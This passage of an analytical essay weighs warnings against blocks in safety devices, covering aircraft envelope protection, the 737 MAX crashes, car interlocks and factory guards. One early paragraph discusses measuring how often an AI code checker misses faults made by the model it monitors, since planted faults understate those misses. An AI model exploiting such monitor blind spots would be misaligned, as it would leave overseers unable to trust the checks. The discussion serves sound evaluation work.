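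A block makes the evidence harder to collect. Tang and colleagues point out that an assistant that stays silent gets no feedback on whether the user needed help. Similarly, when a block stops an act, nobody sees what would have happened, so the device's maker can count every stopped act as a success. The base rate may also change after installation if people become careless because they expect the device to catch their mistakes.

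### Measurements that would settle a case

The best way to begin is often to run the sensor silently. It records what it would have flagged but neither warns nor blocks, so investigators can follow flagged acts to their outcomes. They also need to check a random sample of the acts it didn't flag, or they will miss the harms it failed to detect. Together, these records give estimates of $q$, $s$ and $f$. If the harm is too serious to let happen, experts can judge the acts in advance without knowing whether the sensor flagged them, and investigators can intervene.

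For very rare harms, testers can plant known faults and see how many the device catches, but planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones. Ghanem proposes measuring this difference for AI systems that check other AI systems' code. Suppose a checker misses 5% of faults that testers planted independently but 20% of the faults that the code-writing model makes itself. The second miss rate is 4 times the first, which suggests that the two systems tend to miss the same faults. A designer who used only the planted faults would set $s$ at 95% when it is 80%.

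To measure heeding rates, investigators need a trial that shows people the warnings. They have to measure $h$ and $g$ separately, because they can't tell from a single figure, like the warfarin trial's 57%, whether people dropped the right orders. They should measure both again after several months, when the warnings are no longer new. With the example's sensor, observing 100 true warnings takes about 105,000 attempted acts at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, and more than ten million at 1 in 100,000.

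A randomised comparison of the warning and the block would avoid some of these steps, as long as it counted both the harms and the burden of every false block. Investigators would need to follow up people who abandoned a legitimate act and record how long the others waited. When a second person can lift a block, Ghanem suggests comparing that person's override rate with the machine's measured error rate. If the machine sometimes errs and the reviewer never overrules it, the reviewer isn't really checking.

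Sometimes, some plausible estimates will still favor a block while others favor a warning, usually because the harm is too rare to estimate how often it happens. Designers can then try to make false blocks less harmful, for example by making sure that someone is always available to lift them. They can measure within weeks how long it takes to lift a false block, and shortening that time strengthens the case for blocking at any base rate.

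## Who has the last word when sensors may be wrong: aircraft

A false block does little harm when a pharmacist answers at once, but a pilot close to the ground can't call anyone for help. If flight-control software wrongly stops a manoeuvre, the pilot has a few seconds to get around it. Aircraft makers have disagreed for decades about whether pilots should be able to override the software.

### How envelope protection works

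In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, and the computers move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Software can therefore alter a command before it takes effect. *Envelope protection* alters commands to keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it can fly safely. According to Airbus (2023), the technology on its airliners dates largely to the A320 of 1988 and has been standard on every new programme since.

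The software limits several quantities:

- *Angle of attack* is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.
- *Load factor* is lift divided by weight, measured in g. Too much of it can bend or break the structure.
- *Bank angle* is how far the aircraft leans to one side.
- *Speed* has an upper limit to protect the structure and a lower one to prevent a stall.

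The *control law* is the rule that turns the pilot's input into movements of the control surfaces. For load factor, it can be as simple as

$$n_{\text{act}} = \min(n_{\text{stick}},\ 2.5).$$

The aircraft gets no more than 2.5 g, however hard the pilot pulls back on the stick. Airbus's bank limit of 67° is about the angle at which a level turn reaches this load limit, because a level turn at bank angle $\varphi$ needs a load factor of $1/\cos\varphi$, which is 2 at 60° and 2.5 at 66°.

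Capping the load factor is close to a pure block, because the software withholds only the part of the pilot's command that exceeds the limit. Other protections automate an action. If the angle of attack on an Airbus A330 exceeds its limit, the computers push the nose down, even if the pilot has not touched the stick. This difference matters a great deal when the sensor data are wrong.

When sensors or computers disagree too much, an Airbus switches to a simpler control law with fewer protections. The last of these, direct law, has none, but the crew can't select it by hand, according to Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus*. An airliner has to keep flying, so its designers chose to remove the protections and return full control to the pilot.

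### Limits that hold and limits that yield

Pilots cannot override Airbus's limits while the normal control law is working. The usual argument for these limits is that human error plays a part in most airline accidents. Flight Deck Friend's *Airbus vs Boeing Differences in Design Philosophy* adds the commercial argument that using the same technology on every model makes training and maintenance cheaper.

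Boeing's design philosophy makes the pilot "the final authority". On its fly-by-wire airliners, beginning with the 777, the controls get heavier near a flight limit and the crew sees and hears warnings, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed the limit. The heavier controls act as a block that the pilot can override, and the override is well chosen because pulling hard takes deliberate effort but almost no time.

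Aviation Today (1999) gives the pilots' case for limits that they can override. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull 5 g in a Boeing if necessary to avoid it. Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot at the Air Line Pilots Association, conceded that pulling more than 3.8 g might damage the aircraft, but pointed out that hitting terrain would damage it more severely.

Rogers is right, but the extra g helps only in some cases. The greatest load factor a wing can produce is about $(V/V_s)^2$, where $V$ is the speed and $V_s$ is the stalling speed in level flight. If the stalling speed is 150 knots, the wing can't reach 2.5 g below 237 knots, so a 2.5 g limit makes no difference below that speed. At 300 knots, levelling out from a 15° descent takes about 55 metres of height at 2.5 g and 30 metres at 3.75 g, ignoring the time the load takes to build up. The yielding limit would save an aircraft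 that had between 30 and 55 metres of height available.

At lower speeds, a hard limit on angle of attack can be the better tool because it lets a frightened pilot pull all the way back without stalling. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of an A320, and Captain Chesley Sullenberger glided it into the Hudson River. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the limit was active shortly before touchdown and let him hold the stick fully back without risking a stall. The aircraft was flying slower than he had intended and hit the water hard enough to damage the rear fuselage, but all 155 people on board survived.

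Airbus and Boeing aircraft are also more alike than the slogans suggest. An airline pilot, in a letter in Marginal Revolution's *More on the difference between Airbus and Boeing control systems* (2013), points out that both warn or resist the pilot near the edge of the flight envelope and automatically reduce thrust when flying too fast. The pilot thinks Airbus has slightly more of these systems and sets them to act slightly earlier. The industry has not settled on one approach either, and a safety plan described in SKYbrary's *SE040* calls for protection in new designs "using hard or soft limits".

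### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia in clear weather when its nose suddenly dropped. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, traces the fault to one of three units that supply flight data. That unit had begun to send brief false values, or spikes, probably because it was labelling one quantity as another, so that an altitude could arrive as an angle of attack.

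With three sources, one wrong value should do no harm, and for most data the computers took the middle value. Airbus had a good reason to treat angle of attack differently. Two of the three sensors were close together on the right side of the fuselage, and both could be wrong in the same way if the aircraft slipped sideways. The computers would then discard the left sensor's value even if it was the most accurate. To avoid this, they averaged the values from the left sensor and one of the right ones.

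To guard against spikes, the computers compared each value with the middle one. If either of the two sensors being averaged differed too much, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than a second, they rejected that source for the rest of the flight. But after the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next average without checking it. They could therefore accept a spike if it was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ended and the spike before it had lasted less than a second.

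Suppose the true angle was 2° and the faulty unit reported 50°. The middle value would be 2°, but the average would be 26°, far beyond the stall limit. A faulty reading of 60° would have been safer, because the average would have been 31° and the system drops this protection above 30°.

Two automatic corrections responded to the false reading. One could move the elevators by up to 4° and the other by up to 6°, and the software added them together. The captain pulled back immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The computers' command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. A weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The system then reverted to a control law without this protection, and the captain flew by hand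 to the nearest suitable airport.

The injuries came from the part of envelope protection that acts on its own. Nobody had commanded anything unsafe, so a device that could only refuse commands would have left the aircraft flying level, at least until the captain wanted to pull up.

This was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, and Airbus redesigned the software afterwards. Below 500 feet, the original design already prevented spikes from pushing the nose down. The protection acted only after the angle of attack had stayed above the limit for two seconds, and the computers rejected a faulty source after one second. The same delay at cruising height would have weakened that day's pitch-down, but it would also have delayed the response to a real stall.

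### The A320 software recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The pitch-down lasted four or five seconds and probably happened as one flight-control computer took over from another, according to the preliminary notice in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from the French investigation agency BEA.

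Airbus suspected a recent software version on these computers and warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt their data. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported that the fix could affect a significant share of a fleet of about 6,000 jets. Regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight. *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026), from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, describes the worst case as an elevator movement that the aircraft's structure could not withstand. The April proposal kept the ban on the suspect version and clarified which replacements airlines could use.

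A particle from space can flip a single binary digit in a computer, which is enough to turn a stored 2 into a 66. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains that aircraft usually tolerate such errors because several channels do the same calculation and outvote the one that is wrong. Software can also store three copies of each critical value. Daniels suspects that the new software version added a function that the other channels did not check, but calls this a guess, and the NTSB had not finished its investigation.

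The evidence shows that a flight-control computer can move an aircraft without a pilot's command, and that a software update can weaken safeguards that worked before. It does not show that envelope protection caused this pitch-down.

### Automatic recovery from a dive

Auto GCAS, the US Air Force system that saved the unconscious F-16 student in 2016, takes even more control from the pilot. It finds the aircraft's position by satellite navigation and scans a stored map of the terrain around the predicted flight path. It intervenes only when its simulated recovery would barely clear the ground, then flies that recovery and returns control once the path ahead is clear. The pilot does not have to do anything, but there is an override, according to Defence Blog.

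Fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose. A system that interrupted these dives would spoil attacks, and pilots would want to switch it off, so the designers ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". An unnecessary recovery is called a *nuisance activation*. The system avoids these mainly by waiting until the last moment, when a pilot who meant to pull up would normally have done so already.

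The 2016 case shows how much this wait helps. The aircraft was falling at over 900 feet a second, so a warning that gave the pilot three seconds to respond would have had to sound at least 2,700 feet higher, and many deliberate dives pass through that height. Waiting therefore raises the base rate, the share of interrupted dives that would otherwise have ended in a crash. But it also leaves little room to recover if the position or the map is wrong.

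According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a test team flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries before Auto GCAS entered service. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved, the highest published count. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. Both pages are undated, so the smaller count is probably older. Neither gives the number of nuisance activations, which a full comparison would need.

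The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. According to Air Combat Command, an analyst named Mapes calculated before the system was adopted that each dollar spent on it would save $65 worth of aircraft.

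The F-35 has had Auto GCAS since 2019, and other air forces now want it for their F-16s. Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up installation after an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026. Liberty Times' *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that testing of new flight-control software began in July and the air force expects to finish the work by the end of 2028. The older jets have analogue flight computers, which engineers must first convert to a partly digital design. On 2 December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system that takes control of its F-16s before a crash.

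### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed their noses down because of a false angle-of-attack reading. The Lion Air Flight 610 crash killed 189 people in October 2018, and the Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crash killed 157 in March 2019.

The 737 MAX had MCAS because of its engines, which are larger than those on the previous 737 and mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall and in some tight manoeuvres, they made the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. According to a review by the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, MCAS restored the required feel by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tended to drop.

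The original MCAS design relied on one angle-of-attack sensor. On the Lion Air jet, that sensor was a replacement that a repair shop had miscalibrated. The pilots could counter MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control columns, which also move the stabiliser. But releasing the switches reset MCAS, and if the false reading persisted, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

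Each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position. If MCAS moved it two units and the pilot moved it back one and a half each time, it would be three units out of position after six rounds. In the accidents, the error grew until the crew could no longer counter it with the elevators alone.

The crews also had to work out what was happening amid several other alerts and false indications. An "AOA DISAGREE" message should have appeared when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings, but it worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional display. Nine days after the first crash and four months before the second, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for a stabiliser that moves on its own. The order was meant as a stopgap until Boeing changed the software, and it relied on pilots recognising the fault in time.

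The FAA kept the aircraft on the ground in the United States until November 2020. It required these changes, among others:

- MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5°.
- It acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high.
- It stops while the pilot can still control the nose with the column alone.
- A second computer check can shut down false stabiliser commands.
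- The disagreement message works on every aircraft.
- Pilots receive new procedures and training, and repair shops make an extra check of the sensor.

With only two sensors, the software can't determine which one is wrong when they disagree, so it has to switch itself off. That is acceptable because the FAA's tests found that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules with or without MCAS. The FAA also required that safety after any foreseeable stabiliser fault should not depend on how quickly the crew completed a procedure. Boeing's *737 Updates* says that pilots can still override MCAS at any time, although in the original design the most natural override stopped it for only five seconds.

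MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down rather than only refusing a command, so the 346 deaths are evidence against automation that acts repeatedly on one unchecked sensor, and only indirectly against blocking devices. Given the same false reading, a device that could only refuse nose-up commands would not have driven the aircraft into a dive. It could still have been deadly, because a pilot who has just taken off needs to climb. The accidents also do not support Airbus's hard limits over the limits Boeing lets pilots override, because MCAS departed from Boeing's own principle that the pilot has the final say.

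### What separated the successes from the failures

| System | When it acts | Check on the data | How long it acts | Pilot's way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | When recovery is about to become impossible | Stays off if a supporting system fails | One recovery | Override |
| A330 protection in 2008 | At once above 500 feet | Three sources, with a gap in the check | Under two seconds | None for about two seconds |
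| Original MCAS | When one sensor shows a high angle | None against the second sensor | Repeatedly | Trim switches stop it briefly; a procedure stops it fully |
| Revised MCAS | When both sensors agree on a high angle | Off if they differ by more than 5.5° | Once per event | The control column is always enough |

The A330 had independent data sources and its system acted only briefly, and everyone on board survived. The original MCAS had neither feature. Brief, limited action therefore seems to matter even more than good sensors, because it reduces the harm when the sensors are wrong. The pilots' override must also work during the fault that makes it necessary. The MAX crews could override MCAS, but they first had to diagnose the problem while the aircraft was getting harder to fly.

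Auto GCAS's late trigger is harder to copy in stall protection. Auto GCAS can wait because the recovery manoeuvre is predictable and the terrain is fixed and mapped. When a wing is close to stalling in turbulence, the software has less information to calculate how long it can wait.

These are only a few cases, and the systems differ in many other ways. Auto GCAS's task is also easier in one respect, because a strapped-in fighter pilot can withstand a violent pull-up that would injure passengers walking around an airliner's cabin.

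### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Accident rates can't yet show whether hard or yielding limits are safer. Arjun Singh, an airline pilot, reports an 89% reduction in loss-of-control accidents for the latest generation of aircraft with envelope protection. But he includes the Boeing 777 and 787, whose limits yield, so the figure combines both kinds. Some of the reduction may also come from newer aircraft's better displays and engines, or from better pilot training at the airlines that fly them.

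Comparing two designs by counting failures like the one on Qantas Flight 72 would take far too long. If one design had such a failure every 28 million flight hours and the other had them twice as often, 280 million hours on each would produce about 10 failures on the first and 20 on the second. If the two designs actually failed equally often, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

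Flight recorders could provide an answer sooner, because pilots reach the limits much more often than they crash. On an Airbus, investigators could find every case in which a pilot asked for more than the limit allowed, then simulate what the extra load or bank would have done. On a Boeing, they could check each time a pilot pushed past the limit to see whether it avoided a collision or only strained the aircraft. This is the same test of selective overrides that hospitals need. Simulator trials could add the rare cases by randomly assigning crews to limits they can or cannot override, with some crews facing a mountain and others a false sensor reading.

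Whether the pilot or the device should have the last word may depend on the limit. An airliner pilot has no good reason to stall the wing, so a hard limit on angle of attack has almost no downside while its data are right. But overloading the structure to avoid a mountain can be the correct choice, which favours a load limit that the pilot can override. Angle-of-attack data were wrong on Qantas Flight 72 and in both 737 MAX crashes, so a hard limit on angle of attack needs strong checks on its data and must disengage quickly when the data fail.

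## Whether people accept a block or defeat it: cars and factory machines

Car owners can disable a seat-belt interlock with pliers, and machinists can disable a guard switch in much the same way, so these blocks protect people only as long as users accept them.

### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

In the early 1970s most Americans did not wear seat belts. From 1972, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required most new cars to have a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in a front seat was unbelted. Drivers silenced the buzzer by keeping the belt buckled behind them or by tying a knot in it.

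NHTSA then switched to a block. 1974 model-year cars would not start until the people in front sat down and then fastened their belts. The circuit checked the order, so buckling the belt before sitting down no longer worked.

The effect was large. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) reports that observers in six metropolitan areas found 59% of drivers in 1974 models wearing a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 models with only the buzzer. In a survey of 19 cities, the figures were 67% and 28%.

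An earlier test in rental cars gave misleading results. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock and on about 50% with only a buzzer, which was not a significant difference. But people rarely tamper with a rental car, and the buzzer had no detectable effect in privately owned cars. A third of the drivers in the rental test did say they would disconnect the system in their own car.

Many owners did so. A few years later, a survey reported by Automotive Fleet found belt use of 29.2% in 1974 models and 21.1% in 1976 models, which had never had the interlock. The gap had shrunk from more than 30 percentage points to about eight, though the surveys used different samples.

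Complaints also reached Congress, which ended the mandate in October 1974, little more than a year after it took effect. The new law barred NHTSA from requiring either an interlock or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. The short reminder that replaced them had almost no effect in a study of rental cars in Phoenix, where 13.1% of drivers with the reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers without it. So the backlash against the interlock also stopped NHTSA from requiring a persistent warning, which might have worked better.

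The Transportation Research Board blames the interlock's hasty introduction without proper field trials, at a time when belts were awkward and no state required people to wear them. The interlock also stopped people from doing harmless things, such as sitting in the driveway with the engine idling. It clashed with habit too, because most drivers who wear a belt fasten it after starting the engine.

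A later experiment by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, shows how much the timing of a block affects whether drivers accept it. Its interlock let the engine start but kept the car out of gear until the driver buckled up. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that the device initially blocked all 16 participants who said they always wore a belt, because they reached for the gearshift before buckling up. About 80% of all participants still found it acceptable, while only 32% favoured an ignition interlock.

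State laws eventually got most Americans to wear seat belts, which the interlock had failed to do. New York passed the first such law in 1984, when 14% of Americans wore belts. By 1992, 62% did. Congress lifted the limit on warnings in 2012 but still bars NHTSA from requiring a belt interlock. A 2025 rule requires stronger warnings for the front seats and new ones for the back, though NHTSA has since eased it at the industry's request, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

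### Alcohol interlocks

The alcohol interlock has lasted much longer, even though it is more intrusive. The driver blows into a handset, where a fuel cell oxidises any alcohol in the breath and produces a current proportional to the amount. The car will start only if the reading is below a set level, which is usually far below the legal limit for driving.

A sober friend could blow into the handset and walk away, so the device requires further tests at random times during the trip. If the driver fails one, the device logs the failure, and a technician or the authorities later read the log. It leaves the engine running because a car that stalls in traffic is dangerous. Many devices also photograph whoever is blowing.

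The best early evidence comes from a randomised trial of 1,387 repeat offenders in Maryland, which Beck and colleagues published in 1999. Within a year, 2.4% of those assigned to an interlock programme committed another alcohol-related traffic offence, compared with 6.7% of the others. A 2011 review by Elder and colleagues covered 15 studies and found that re-arrests fell by a median of 67% while the device was in the car. Most of those studies were not randomised, and offenders who agree to an interlock may be more determined to stop drinking and driving than those who refuse one.

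The interlock's benefit ends when it is removed. Neither the 2011 review nor an earlier Cochrane review found a lasting reduction in reoffending. The device prevents drunk driving but does not cure the drinking problem or teach a new habit, so some US states keep it in the car until the driver has gone several months without a failed test.

Many drivers tolerate the interlock because the alternative is losing their licence. Tampering can bring a new penalty, and the log makes it easier to detect. Courts can impose an interlock because a conviction justifies treating that driver differently. Convicted drivers are also more likely to attempt what the interlock blocks, so a larger share of the blocks will be correct, as with speed limiters for repeat offenders.

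Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) counts more than 5.7 million blocked attempts to drive drunk in the United States since 2006, including over 336,000 in 2025 (Walford, 2026, *In-Car Breathalyzers Have Stopped 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts*). This differs from the number of drunk trips prevented, because a driver who fails the breath test may try again ten minutes later and be counted twice, or may borrow another car.

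### A detector in every new car

In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to extend the idea to everyone by requiring new cars to detect drunk or impaired drivers "passively", without a breath tube or any other action by the driver, and to prevent or limit driving. The deadline for the rule was November 2024. As of late October 2026, NHTSA had not proposed one, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026).

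NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, explains why. No production car can passively detect whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit, and error rates near that limit are still unacceptably high. Engineers are working on sensors that measure alcohol in the cabin air or through the skin of a finger, and on cameras that detect signs of impairment in the driver's eyes and steering.

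Even a small error rate is a problem because people drive so often. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and an estimated 127 million of them, about one in 1,800, involve a driver impaired by alcohol. NHTSA warns that a detector with 99.9% accuracy could still make millions to tens of millions of errors a year. A simple calculation gives a higher figure. A detector that is wrong on one sober trip in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 227 million trips a year, roughly one for each licensed driver, and nearly two-thirds of its flags would be false.

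The benefit is also large. IIHS estimates that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year once every car has it, a figure MADD (2026) often cites. There would be about 22,700 false blocks for every life saved. NHTSA values a prevented death at about $14.1 million, so counting deaths alone, the device would be worth having if a false block cost less than about $620 on average. A two-minute wait and a second test would cost far less than that, but being stranded on a cold night or on the way to a hospital could cost far more.

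At 99% accuracy, the break-even figure falls to about $62. NHTSA knows of no technology close to 99.9%, so the present obstacle is sensor accuracy. Blocking only drivers who are well over the limit and warning those near it would reduce false blocks. But the law calls for a device that can block at the legal limit, where drivers over and under it are hardest to tell apart.

Preventing a car from starting is fairly safe, but a driver may become impaired, or the detector may first register the impairment, while the car is moving. NHTSA warns that stopping the car in a traffic lane could have serious unintended consequences.

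Opponents call the technology a "kill switch". House Freedom Caucus chairman Andy Harris told Breitbart News (*Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*) that a federal government "controlling your car in the name of safety is straight-up dystopian". A Pennsylvania congressman quoted by ArcaMax argued that the law punishes everybody for a crime only some people commit. Supporters answer that nobody has a right to drive drunk and that the claim of a government-controlled switch is false (MADD, April 2026).

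The supporters are right about the wording of the law. It defines a system in the car that detects impairment and limits driving, and it gives nobody remote control. The objection about innocent drivers is stronger, because most false blocks would affect sober people. Privacy is also a fair concern, since a camera that tracks a driver's eyes on every trip could record much more than drunkenness.

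Votes in Congress have gone both ways. In January 2026 the House rejected an amendment to defund the requirement, 268 to 164 (House Democratic Whip, *H.R. 7148*, 2026). In June the House Appropriations Committee adopted a similar amendment, 33 to 26, then approved the spending bill containing it, 34 to 27 (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’*, 2026). That amendment would let the transportation secretary study the technology but would not fund a rule. In July Representative Scott Perry introduced a bill to repeal the requirement, citing privacy and cost (McGreevy, *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*, 2026).

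The seat-belt interlock reached the road before Congress killed it. This one may not get that far.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has met far less resistance from drivers. It uses radar or cameras to estimate how soon the car will hit whatever is in front. The system usually warns the driver first and brakes if the driver does too little. Because AEB takes an action of its own, it is automation rather than a pure block, but it raises the same question of whether people will leave it on.

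People mostly accept a block. In a 2018 study, IIHS researchers checked cars brought to dealerships for service and found front crash prevention switched on in 93% of the cars that had it. Lane-keeping systems were on in only about half. A lane system may beep or tug at the wheel several times on an ordinary trip, while automatic emergency braking does nothing on nearly all trips.

PARTS, a partnership through which NHTSA and carmakers share data, reported in 2025 that automatic emergency braking (AEB) had reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 49%. The reduction was 46% for 2015–2017 models and 52% for 2021–2023 models. The version that detects pedestrians and cyclists reduced frontal crashes with them by only 9%.

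Nobody has a comparably good figure for false braking. In 2024 NHTSA widened an investigation into unexpected braking to about three million Hondas, but complaints don't show how often false braking happens, because many drivers don't report it and others may blame the car for braking that was justified. A sudden stop may only startle the driver on an empty road, but it could kill someone if a lorry is close behind.

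A US rule issued in May 2024 would require much more capable systems. Cars would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision is imminent, and detect pedestrians in the dark (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). NHTSA estimates that the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year. Carmakers sued in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025. Their trade group had called the rule "disastrous" and predicted that it would endlessly frustrate drivers.

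On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency cites tests in which 2025 models could not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in low light, and asks for data on false braking and its dangers. In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary, particularly as the government is speeding up the approval of driverless cars that depend on automatic braking.

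The rule would save lives sooner if it took effect in 2029, but a system tuned to brake at 90 mph for a dim shape may also brake more often for shadows. If drivers switched it off because of this, they would also lose the protection that works well today. The missing data on false braking would help show how serious that risk is.

### Speed assistance in the European Union

Since July 2024, every new car sold in the EU must have intelligent speed assistance. Carmakers can choose between a sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back and a system that gently reduces power. Drivers can override all of these by pressing the pedal harder, and they can switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

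Most carmakers chose a beep, which is probably the cheapest option and, judging by older trials, among the least effective. The system also sometimes gets the speed limit wrong. The EU's technical rules require it to identify the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a test drive, so a car that meets the standard could show the wrong limit for two kilometres of a 20-kilometre commute. A driver who hears a false warning every morning has a good reason to turn the system off.

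There is still little evidence on how often European drivers do so. Evidence on crashes is also limited, because the cars are new and speeding has many other causes. Lai and Carsten analysed older British trials of a speed limiter with an override and found that the limiter reduced speeding. But drivers tended to override it on the roads where it was most needed, and the drivers who overrode it most were those who would have benefited most from it.

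This is the opposite of the selective override that hospitals hope for. Most doctors want the patient to live, but a driver who overrides a speed limiter often just wants to go faster.

The results can be better when an employer owns the car. New York City put speed limiters in part of its municipal fleet, with a button that lifts the limit for 15 seconds. A federal evaluation found that the time drivers spent well above the limit fell by about 64%. These drivers were at work and their employer could see the records, so the result is weak evidence of what private owners would do. Still, the short override is worth copying, because it lets a driver finish overtaking without leaving the limiter off afterward.

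### Defeated guards in factories

A factory worker also has an employer watching, but the employer may want the block removed. In a 2006 study of tampering with guards and interlocks on metalworking machines, the federation of German accident insurers estimated that people defeated about 37% of these devices, some permanently and others occasionally. Tampering contributed to about a quarter of accidents at such machines, and roughly a third of companies tolerated it. These are estimates from people who work in safety, not counts from surprise inspections, so the true figures could be quite different.

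Workers often defeated guards because the machine was hard to use with the guard working, and seldom out of recklessness. Someone setting up a lathe may need to see the tool meet the metal, but the guard switch stops the machine as soon as the door opens. If a machine jams 20 times in a shift and takes 90 seconds to restart each time, the worker loses half an hour. If the company pays by output, the guard also reduces the worker's pay.

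The usual response is to make guard switches harder to defeat. A worker can defeat a plain magnetic switch with a spare magnet, whereas a coded switch responds only to its matching actuator. This helps prevent casual tampering, but the worker still has to clear the jam and may now remove the whole guard.

Insurers and standards bodies have put more effort into removing people's motive for defeating guards. Since 2013, ISO 14119, the international standard for guard interlocks, has included a table for this purpose. The designer lists every task, such as setting up, changing tools, cleaning and clearing faults, and notes whether someone can do it in one of the machine's normal modes with the guards working, and whether defeating the guard would make it faster or easier. If a task is impossible without defeating a guard, the designer needs to provide another way to do it.

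For the lathe, that could be a setup mode that lets the door stay open but turns the spindle slowly, and only while the worker holds down a switch. For the jamming machine, it could be a door that unlocks sooner, a restart from the point where the work stopped, or a feed that doesn't jam. A larger window may be enough if people only open the door to look inside. Each of these changes weakens the block slightly or costs some money, but a guard that allows slow, controlled movement protects more people than a stricter one that workers have defeated by taping a magnet to its switch.

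### Table saws that stop on contact with skin

Woodworkers often take the guard off a table saw because it gets in the way of some cuts and hides the blade. SawStop, an American company, developed a saw that protects fingers without needing a guard. It puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Wood hardly affects the signal, but a finger conducts electricity and changes it at once. The saw then drives an aluminium block into the teeth, stopping the blade within about five milliseconds, so the injury is usually a small nick instead of an amputation.

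The saw feels no different to use until the brake triggers, so users have little reason to switch the system off. Very wet wood is an exception because it can also conduct enough electricity to trigger the brake. A false stop ruins the brake cartridge and usually the blade, and replacing both can easily cost over $100. The saw therefore has a bypass mode for such material, which the user must select again for each use.

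Stephen Gass, the inventor, petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission in 2003 to require this kind of protection. The commission proposed a rule in 2017 and revised it in 2023. Table saws were causing roughly ten amputations a day in the United States, and the commission estimated that the rule's benefits would far exceed its costs. Other toolmakers objected that the rule would sharply raise the price of cheap saws and let SawStop dominate the market through its many patents. SawStop offered in 2024 to open a key patent to everyone if the rule took effect. The commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

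Buyers accept the saw readily, and the resistance came from firms that would have had to build it. Their argument about patents was reasonable while SawStop controlled the patents, but it weakened after the offer and will weaken further as the patents expire. Their argument about price will last longer. If a mandate pushed hobbyists towards old second-hand saws, it would prevent fewer injuries than the commission expected.

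### Do people take more risks when they feel safer?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued, in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, that people can undo the benefit of a safety device without tampering with it. A seat belt makes a crash less harmful to the driver, so driving fast becomes less risky for the driver, who then does more of it. Peltzman compared US road deaths after the regulations of the 1960s with what earlier trends would have predicted, and concluded that the regulations had not reduced deaths overall. Fewer car occupants died in each crash, but there were more crashes, and more pedestrians died.

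According to the Transportation Research Board, wearing a seat belt reduces a car driver's risk of death by about 45%. Belted drivers would have to crash about 82% more often to cancel that benefit ($1/0.55 \approx 1.82$). If they crashed 10% more often, their own risk would still fall by about 40%, but the risk to pedestrians would rise by 10%. Partial compensation is therefore a problem mainly for people outside the car.

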